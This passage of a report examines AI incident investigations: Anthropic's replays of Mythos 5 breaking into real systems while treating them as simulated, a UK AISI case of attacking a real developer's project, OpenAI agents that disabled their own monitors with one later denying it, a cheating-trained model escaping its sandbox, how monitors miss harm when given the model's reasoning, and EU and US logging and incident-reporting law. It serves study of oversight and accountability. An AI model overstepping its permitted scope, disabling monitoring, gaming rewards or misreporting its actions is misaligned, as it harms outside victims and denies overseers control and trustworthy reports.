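The investigation focused on Mythos 5, whose run lasted almost 1,900 actions. Investigators read the reasoning before each action. Early on, the model wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which was correct. When security scanners began installing the package, the model assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

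The investigators tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence by showing fresh copies of the model the output of each tool call, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly labelled only 1% that way. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

Some of this gap may have an innocent explanation, because the original model's prompt stated that there was no internet access, and the fresh copies saw each output without that context. The comparison therefore shows that the context changed how the model read the evidence, but not that the model was careless or dishonest.

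The investigators also paused the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

The answers were inconsistent in other ways. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the investigators described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. When it acknowledged possible harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission and asserted that everything was simulated in 56% of cases. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

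Some of these answers contradicted each other, so they could not all be honest reports of what the model believed, but they don't show which ones were honest. Anthropic found that answers also changed with the wording of the question, and a model may concede a point only because a question implies that the model did something wrong.

### Replays with altered evidence

To test the explanation without relying on the model's account of itself, the investigators ran altered replays from just before a harmful action. Repeating the original tool calls was unsafe, so in the longer replays another Claude model wrote the tools' responses. A language model then judged whether the original model had gone ahead with the harmful action.

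| Model | Change to the recorded text | Replays in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | 100% |
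| Research model | Added a statement to its reasoning that the situation was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's message prohibiting access | 0% |

"Went ahead" means something different for each model, so the percentages can only be compared within a model. For Mythos 5, it means acting outside the test environment at the point where the model committed to its plan. For the research model, it means failing to back off within ten turns, and for Opus 4.7, it means taking any action against the real company.

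The results for Mythos 5 are the best evidence against Anthropic's first explanation. If the model attacked because it believed that everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often. With the added signs of reality, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often. In one replay it wrote that the target looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

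The belief did make some difference, because the model dropped its original plan every time it was told plainly that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish its package. It seems fair to call this reckless, since the model would stop when it had no room for doubt, but not when it merely had good reason to think it was attacking real people.

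A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came last in the context window, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. Anthropic suspects that the model kept going partly because it was already doing so. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

Replaying the research model's run undermined the most encouraging finding in the July account. The model had stopped on its own in the original run, but in replays from the same point it backed off only 5.5% of the time. A single transcript had made a rare outcome look like the model's normal behaviour. The model might still have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten turns, it would stop within 100 turns 43% of the time, but Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent.

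The research model was much more likely to stop when it had permission to give up. The investigators added instructions saying it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. With these instructions, it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was down.

The explanation for Opus 4.7's behavior was different. It had written that the company was real, so more evidence of this made little difference. It also assumed that it was allowed to attack the company, and it usually stopped when the text showed that it wasn't. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to specify what is in scope and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

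All the replays began partway through a run, with the model's earlier behaviour already in the context window, so some of the harmful actions may have been continuations of that behaviour. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, which limits what a replay can show about why they acted as they did in the original event.

### Starting from scratch

Anthropic also built new simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Among newer models, the rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

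The 82% comes from new runs in an invented setting, where an automated auditor actively tried to provoke misbehaviour. It is not the chance that the original incident would happen again. Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in normal use.

In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model reasoned as though the environment, or the people in it, were fake, and this time it was correct. The exercises are therefore a poor guide to what Mythos 5 would do if it had clear evidence that the victims were real. They are still useful for comparing models, though the comparison depends on how the auditor works.

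### Internal activity and training

Investigators used two of the interpretability methods described earlier, translation into text and a type of lens, to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, but the translations for 44 of them suggested that something was real. Using the lens, investigators also found that words such as "perhaps" were slightly more active in these passages than in comparable text.

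Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive. The tool can invent details, and some of its output has a harmless reading. For example, it described one of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the translation may just have paraphrased the text. These results supported the same conclusion as the replays but would not have been enough to change the diagnosis.

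The search for a cause in training was also only partly successful. During reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for completing tasks, classifiers flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% near the end. If training had consistently rewarded this behaviour, the rate should have risen.

In a rarer pattern that looked more like the incident, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. This happened in about 0.025% of episodes. The websites and applications were in fact simulated, and some of these tasks had no legitimate solution. Anthropic suspects that training in so many simulated environments may have biased its models towards assuming they are in one.

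The most informative test compared versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable and weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy. After the incidents, Anthropic's researchers resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a larger set of these exercises.

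On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the midway checkpoint scored an average of 5.2, the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1, and the version with more exercises scored 2.8. Anthropic concluded that leaving the exercises out had been a mistake and had probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

The experiment shows that such training can reduce biased reasoning, which is useful for fixing the problem. It is weaker evidence about what caused the incident, because the new set of exercises was larger than the one Anthropic had left out. The released version also differed in that its training penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

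Another experiment tested a broader theory, that cheating during training leads to more serious misbehaviour later. Researchers trained a Claude model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it misbehaved more severely than any of the production models. This result makes the theory plausible but does not show that it explains what Mythos 5 did.

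### The British inquiry

A separate incident with the same model at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides a partial check on Anthropic's conclusions. UK AISI ran one security exercise 122 times with several models and, unlike Anthropic's partner, deliberately gave them internet access. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

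In the worst of these break-ins, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode with changes, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their earlier text with a summary to save space. The researchers inserted into this summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

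With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task instead, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This strongly supports Anthropic's revised account, because it shows the model acting against a judgement that it gives correctly when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap in models other than Mythos 5. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in circumstances where the models would say that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded an eighth, GPT-6 Astra, because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

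The two inquiries were not fully independent, since the teams shared and discussed their findings. But they studied different incidents and edited different parts of the record, so they are unlikely to have made all the same mistakes.

### Why nobody noticed

The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July dated from April, and the fourth went unnoticed from January to August. The evidence had been in Anthropic's logs the whole time, and the company found the first three within a day of starting to look.

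One reason nobody looked is that both companies thought the tests had no internet connection. Another is that the models were supposed to break into systems, so a transcript of a real attack could look like an ordinary exercise. The victims did not raise the alarm either, and the two organisations Anthropic could reach had not detected anything when it contacted them.

Anthropic's monitoring also had a gap. The company watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It says the gap was widest for tests run by outside companies, but does not give the sample size. A random sample of 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six that led to a break-in. A 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

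Reading more transcripts might not have been enough. Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on the recorded incidents. When the monitor was given Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. It flagged about 50% without the reasoning.

But removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had done, and it flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone. For high-risk tasks, a company could run its monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm.

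### The records that made it possible

The investigation depended mainly on complete transcripts, which Anthropic still had months later. They contained the prompts, the reasoning, and every tool call with its result.

Anthropic also still had the models. Replays and follow-up questions required the same versions involved in the incidents, including an unreleased research model and, for the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6. The training experiment required a checkpoint from midway through training, and the search for biased reasoning required training transcripts.

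Anthropic lacked a reliable record of which runs could reach the internet. It wrote in its prompts that none could, and its first search missed a set of runs that did. A designer could avoid this by having software test the connection at the start of each run and log the result, along with every outside address the run contacts. Investigators could then use a simple search of the logs to find runs with unexpected access, without interpreting the model's behaviour.

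Training may also have made the chain of thought a less reliable record. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. It normally avoids doing so because this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic did not name the affected models.

There were too many outputs for people to check them all, and language models classified most of them, so some classifications may be wrong. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. A day after publishing the September assessment, Anthropic also corrected its statement that the research model had penetrated several neighbouring systems, as the model had entered only one.

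### METR's investigation

Anthropic had chosen which evidence to publish about its own product, so an outside review was an obvious next step. By 9 September it had signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR can see transcripts from before, during and after the incidents, and can interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

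According to The Decoder, METR had already said such an investigation should include running the models involved, reproducing the behaviour in similar situations, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and checking whether the behaviour goes back to particular training runs. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing access to all transcripts and the ability to run the relevant models. It has not mentioned training records in its public descriptions, although the "wide-ranging access" it promised in September may include them.

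METR does not appear to have published a report on the four incidents by early December. It has published two other reviews of Anthropic's work, under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but redacted nothing.

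METR's reviewers had much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could share less of what they saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on redacted material. If similar terms apply to the incident review, readers may get METR's verdict on Anthropic's explanation without being able to check all the reasons for it.

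### Two cases OpenAI could not explain

In October 2026, OpenAI published an account of two incidents but did not settle on a cause. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that both happened during internal coding work. On 3 October, an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been instructed not to send messages on the company's chat app, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, an agent using GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that one agent later denied what it had done.

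OpenAI suggested that the agents might have followed their instructions too zealously or might tend to evade monitoring, but said it did not yet have a satisfying answer. Its uncertainty is probably to its credit, because Anthropic's first account was more definite and turned out to be wrong in an important respect.

The explanations lead to different predictions, which investigators could test by replaying the runs with changes. For the first case, they could remove the instruction about chat messages. If the agent then left the alerts on, the instruction was probably the reason it had switched them off. They could also replace the security alerts with routine notices about finished jobs. An agent that was only trying to avoid sending messages should switch off both kinds equally often, while one that was evading oversight should switch off the security alerts more often.

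Investigators need to check the false denial in the second case separately. If the log shows that the agent copied a file in which the monitor was already missing, the agent may not have registered the removal. That explanation is much less likely if the agent deleted the monitor with a specific command. OpenAI also found several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off, so its investigators have more than two runs to compare.

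## What outside investigators can see and what the law requires

OpenAI can replay its agents' runs because it has the models and the logs. Outsiders usually have neither, even when they have good reason to investigate. A client who lost money, the business that rented the model, and the authority that receives the complaint each see a different part of the system.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can access. White-box access means having the model's weights and the data and settings used to train it. Grey-box access covers the deployment, including logs, prompts, the retrieval store and the agent's traces, but not the model itself. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and response times, and the investigator needs the cooperation of the model's holder to get anything more. In practice, investigators often have only part of what a category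 includes, such as the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt.

### The financial assistant

Their invented case of the financial assistant involves a regulated advice firm and the outside company that supplies the assistant. The assistant has a retrieval store, records of clients' earlier conversations and a tool that carries out transactions, subject to automatic policy checks. Over several weeks it starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes a transaction that nobody authorised.

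Several causes are plausible. Someone may have poisoned the examples used to fine-tune the model, planted a false entry in the retrieval store or inserted instructions through a prompt injection. The provider may have updated the model, or the transaction tool may have weak authorisation rules. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want investigators to consider that nobody attacked the system, since a model that works as built can still produce a harmful output.

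| | Model provider (white box) | Advice firm (grey box) | Regulator (black box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can collect | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Prompts, client conversations, retrieval store, tool calls, policy-check logs | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over |
| Preserves | Signed copies of the weights and data | A frozen copy of the retrieval store and time-stamped traces | Transcripts and reported version names |
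| Concludes | Poisoned fine-tuning examples are linked to the steering | The retrieval entry alone does not reproduce the steering, and the policy checks ran as configured | The steering is systematic, but its cause is unclear |
| Confidence | High | Medium | Low |

The firm can rule out a lot by itself. If replays with the suspicious retrieval entry don't reproduce the steering, the entry is probably not the whole cause. The finding about the policy checks is weaker, because a check can run as configured and still allow a bad transaction if the configuration is too lax.

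The regulator has to work with a surrogate, a model built to imitate the original's answers. With it, the regulator can show that the steering was a pattern and not a single odd reply. But a surrogate copies behaviour without revealing its cause, so the regulator can't tell whether the fault was in the original model's weights or in the text that model received. There is also no established way to measure how far findings about a surrogate hold for the original.

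The best evidence of poisoning is in the fine-tuning data, which stays with the provider. Dehghantanha and Homayoun see this as a general problem, because the evidence that could best explain an incident is often the hardest for the first affected party to get. The defrauded clients have even less evidence, little more than their own conversations.

### How far to trust the confidence grades

The grades are a sensible starting point, but they should not depend on access alone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods such as training-data attribution are often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard to reproduce independently. A grade of "high" therefore seems generous unless the provider also retrains the model without the suspect examples and the steering stops.

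The provider also has an interest in the outcome. Its finding is more believable here because it blamed its own training data. If it had blamed the firm's retrieval store instead, the regulator could not have checked that claim against the model.

In its final report, the firm expresses high confidence that the training data was poisoned and medium confidence in the route through the deployment. It expresses low confidence in the behaviour that outsiders observed, because the model has since changed. This low rating is puzzling, since if the transcripts are genuine, what the assistant told clients is about the most certain fact in the case. It is less clear how often the assistant would have given such answers, and why. Investigators would do better to rate each claim on its own evidence, regardless of who made it.

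### The EU AI Act after the July 2026 changes

The EU AI Act is the main European law that would require companies to keep such evidence and show it to outsiders. Most of the relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Annex I covers products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In the Act's terms, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses it.

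*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed many of these duties. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The table shows the resulting dates for Annex III systems. Logging duties for Annex I products start later, on 2 August 2028.

| Article | Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
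|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Make the system able to log events automatically | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 18 | Keep technical documentation for ten years | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 and 26 | Keep the automatic logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| 21 | Give an authority access to the logs on a reasoned request | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 73 | Report and investigate serious incidents | Provider | 2 August 2026, but disputed |
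| 86 | Explain a decision to the person it affects | Deployer | 2 August 2026, with the same doubt |

Article 86 entitles a person to a clear and useful account of what part an AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. It covers every Annex III use except critical infrastructure. Someone refused a loan could ask how much the bank relied on a credit score and what the main grounds for the refusal were. As Mahale reads it, the person can't demand to know how the system produced the score. The explanation is for users, and an investigator would need much more. The bank has to provide the explanation, although the company that built the system probably knows more about how it works.

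On these dates, the right to an explanation takes effect 16 months before anyone has to keep the logs that could support one. A bank can still explain a refusal during this period, but if the applicant disputes the explanation, there may be no record to check it against.

### Are Articles 73 and 86 in force?

Mahale treats both articles as in force since 2 August 2026, and *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, gives the same date. But Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, tells companies that the duty to report serious incidents involving Annex III systems begins on 2 December 2027.

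The disagreement likely comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, which sets out when each part of the Act applies. The new regulation did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Articles 73 and 86, but it did postpone Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so there is nothing yet to report or explain.

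Read literally, the dates support Mahale's reading, but the bank's may be closer to what authorities will enforce. Until a court or the European Commission settles the matter, a company is safer acting as if both duties apply. This will take fairly little extra work if the company already keeps good traces.

### What the logs have to contain

Mahale claims that the Act sets no minimum log content for any Annex III use except remote biometric identification. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, largely supports this. Its first paragraph requires systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The second requires that these include events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider after the system is on the market, and monitoring by the deployer. Only the third paragraph lists what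 the logs must contain, and it applies only to remote biometric identification.

The article's second paragraph sets a minimum through the purposes logs must serve, so "no minimum" is slightly too strong. Logs that recorded only when a credit-scoring system was switched on, for example, would hardly help anyone identify a risk. But the article doesn't mention the context window, the model version or individual tool calls. Two lenders could therefore both have a good case that they comply, even if only one kept enough records for an investigator to find out why its system rejected an applicant.

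Even the biometric list omits data an investigator would need. It requires records of the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. If a system fails to recognise someone who is in the database, there is no match, so the list does not require anyone to keep the image.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* interprets the article as more demanding than Mahale does. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, a log might show that a loan officer approved a score but not whether the officer had looked at the reasons for it. Article 12 doesn't apply yet, so no authority can have settled this disagreement by enforcing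 it.

Companies may hope that a technical standard will list what they must log. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. But in its request for a logging standard, which is only 32 words long, the Commission tells the standards bodies to "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12". Mahale calls this circular because the Act leaves the detail to the standard and the request refers back to the Act.

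The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was open for comments until 20 August 2026. Writing in September, Mahale had not seen the draft, because drafts at that stage are not public. Mahale also found no published reference to any harmonised standard under the Act. The final version could still contain a useful list of fields, but companies designing logs now can't wait for it. They would do better to start from the causes of unexpected results that they may need to tell apart.

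### Agents, and logs that expire

The Act's documentation and record-keeping provisions for high-risk systems do not use the words "agent" or "orchestration". An agent that combines a model with several outside services counts as one system with one provider. Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs "under their control", so the Act may not require anyone to keep the whole trace.

The documentation will also be kept 20 times as long as the logs. If a person complains eight months after being refused a loan, the authority may find a thorough description of how the system works in general but no record of what it did on the day of the refusal. Banks must keep these logs as part of their records under financial services law, but Mahale points out that those rules were not designed for tracing an output to its cause.

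Authorities can also request documentation and the data used for training and testing. They can get source code only if they give reasons and have found the other material insufficient. Someone with all this could still be unable to replay a decision, because replaying it requires the model version that made it, and none of these articles mentions keeping old versions available.

### Investigating a serious incident

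The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. Sidhu and colleagues list the categories: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count, so a wrong painkiller dose that a pharmacist notices before anyone takes it does not have to be reported.

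The wrong dose might not be reportable under Article 73 even if it harmed someone. For AI systems that are medical devices, the article requires reports only of fundamental rights infringements, presumably because medical device law has its own reporting rules.

The European Commission's *Article 73* reproduces the amended text, which sets the reporting deadlines. Providers must report an incident as soon as they establish a causal link between it and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They have at most 15 days from when they or the deployer become aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

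These deadlines leave little time to find a cause. Anthropic identified Claude's first three break-ins on 24 July 2026, published an explanation six days later, and had revised it twice by 9 September. A report filed on the fifteenth day would have contained the explanation that the company later withdrew. Article 73 does allow an incomplete first report. Sidhu and colleagues say the Commission's draft form suits this approach because companies give a likely cause at first and the definitive one in the final report.

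After reporting, the provider has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A provider that wants to try removing the suspect fine-tuning examples should therefore do so on a copy. Keeping the original is also sensible when making urgent repairs. If the right corrective action is to replace a faulty leaflet, for example, the provider should keep the old one as evidence.

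In the financial assistant case, the advice firm files the incident report, although Article 73 would place that duty first on the assistant's provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's note on the Commission's consultation, explains that the provider's duties pass to the deployer if the deployer can't reach the provider, for instance because it gets no answer within 24 hours. The advice firm would then have to investigate a model it cannot examine. The Act might not treat this assistant as high-risk, however, since recommending financial products is different from assessing credit.

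The European Commission's guidance on incident reporting was due by 2 August 2025. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* presents a draft written when the rules were still expected to apply from August 2026. The draft can help companies prepare a reporting process, but they should not assume its dates are current.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that it covers:

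- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

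Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same definition. An earlier version set a much higher threshold, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

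Most of the unexpected results in earlier sections would fall outside this definition. A wrong dose could kill someone without any loss of control of the model. Claude's break-ins affected real organisations, but nobody has reported any injuries. The OpenAI agents that switched off their own monitoring are a closer match, particularly the one that later denied what it had done. Whether that case qualifies depends partly on whether the agent was being deceptive or had failed to register its own action, and OpenAI had been unable to establish which. A developer may therefore have to investigate an incident before it knows whether it must report it.

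The EU and the two states also define incidents differently. California law can cover deception that has not yet harmed anyone, while the EU's definition requires harm to have occurred. Neither seems likely to produce a full record of near misses, which aviation and other high-risk industries collect routinely.

### Retention periods and zero-retention contracts

Investigators' access to evidence often depends on how long a company chooses to keep its data. A bank that builds a credit-scoring agent on a rented model has to save the logs itself, because it can't count on the model's provider still having them six months later. Anthropic's default retention period, for example, was only 30 days when Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025.

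This matters even more under a zero-retention contract, which can make sense for a hospital that doesn't want patients' conversations stored on another company's servers. Ezell and colleagues suggest that strict criteria for who can get such a contract could reduce some incidents, such as misuse.

They also recommend keeping logs longer in riskier settings, even if no one has reported a problem. Their examples include agents that help with financial decisions, agents with access to users' accounts, and conversations about weapons. The financial assistant would fit the first two. Its misconduct developed over several weeks, so under a 30-day limit the earliest conversations could have been deleted before anyone noticed the pattern.

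### The case for keeping less

Good logs can seriously invade people's privacy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed the risks of AI agents. It describes a paradox in which the records that make an agent accountable can also become a form of surveillance. A medical agent that could make a catastrophic error needs an audit trail, but the trail may contain intimate details about patients. An agent that monitors the devices in someone's home also needs records of what it does, and other people with access to those records could use them for their own purposes.

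Removing names offers limited protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even after an organisation has replaced names with codes or combined people's data. A conversation about a rare illness in a small town may identify the patient even if the name has been removed.

The law also limits how much a company can keep. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the provision under which EU data protection law continues to apply alongside the Act. One principle of data protection law is that organisations should not keep personal data for longer than they need it. Mahale's specification would keep a run's records for ten years, the same period as the technical documentation, but Mahale has not analysed whether data protection law would allow this. Ten years looks hard to justify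 for the full text of every conversation.

Investigators would never use most of that text. Suppose a company handles a million conversations a month and investigates 100 of them. If it keeps everything for six months, it stores six million conversations to have the 600 or so it investigates. A thief who breaks in gets all six million, so storing them puts every user at risk.

Deleting records can also harm people. A patient harmed by a wrong dose may be unable to prove what the assistant wrote, and other patients may get the same answer because nobody could find the fault. Deletion also protects the company from scrutiny. A company may be right to cite its users' privacy when it refuses to show an investigator its records, but it should let the affected users decide whether to share their own conversations.

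This reply justifies keeping only some records for longer. Jenkins and colleagues favour separate retention rules for routine data and for evidence that a regulator might need. A company could delete ordinary conversations after a short period, suspend deletion of any that a user reports or an alert flags, and keep high-stakes ones for longer from the start. It could also keep times, version names and hashes after deleting the text. These records would still show which model version answered and which leaflet it received, but not the answer the patient received.

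A hold on deleting records works only if someone notices the problem before the records are deleted. One of Claude's break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic's staff did not find it until August. It took place in a security test, where the transcripts would contain little or no information about ordinary users. Keeping test and training runs for years threatens privacy much less than keeping customers' conversations, and the storage is probably worth paying for.

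### Redaction and staged access

Outsiders rarely need the whole record at once. Ezell and colleagues recommend including the relevant parts of the log in the first incident report, with sensitive information removed, and keeping the complete version for investigators who ask for it. Jenkins and colleagues suggest basing access on people's roles and disclosing only selected parts of a record. They propose a good test for such a system, which is whether developers, regulators, affected users and courts can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

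Redacting a log can remove the cause of an unexpected result along with the private details. If a client's message contained the hidden instructions that misled the financial assistant, a log with all client messages blacked out would make the model look responsible. Whoever redacts a log should note where text was removed, how long it was and what kind of information it contained, so that an investigator knows what to ask for.

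Protecting trade secrets requires different precautions. A provider may reasonably refuse to send its weights or training data to an outsider, since a leak could be impossible to reverse. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators examine the model on the provider's premises or through a restricted connection, with technical help from the provider's staff. The investigators would get their test results without taking a copy of the model.

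Outsiders already do similar work. The British and American government AI institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, and METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts and staff interviews. But both arrangements depended on the company's consent. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that there is still no standard procedure for getting evidence from a provider, and Ezell and colleagues write that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

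For the financial assistant, a regulator could begin by asking both companies to stop deleting relevant records and to preserve the model version that served the clients. It could then read redacted traces and request the full text of the conversations that matter. If these records did not establish the cause, the provider could replay the conversations on the preserved model while the regulator chose which prompts and retrieval entries to change. Inspectors would need to visit the provider only if the evidence pointed to the model itself. There they could search the fine-tuning data for the fraudulent product and compare the model with an earlier version.

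The request to preserve records has to come first because the later stages may take months. The regulator would also need proof that the model on the provider's premises is the one that advised the clients. Until providers offer version attestation, the regulator would largely have to rely on the provider's word.
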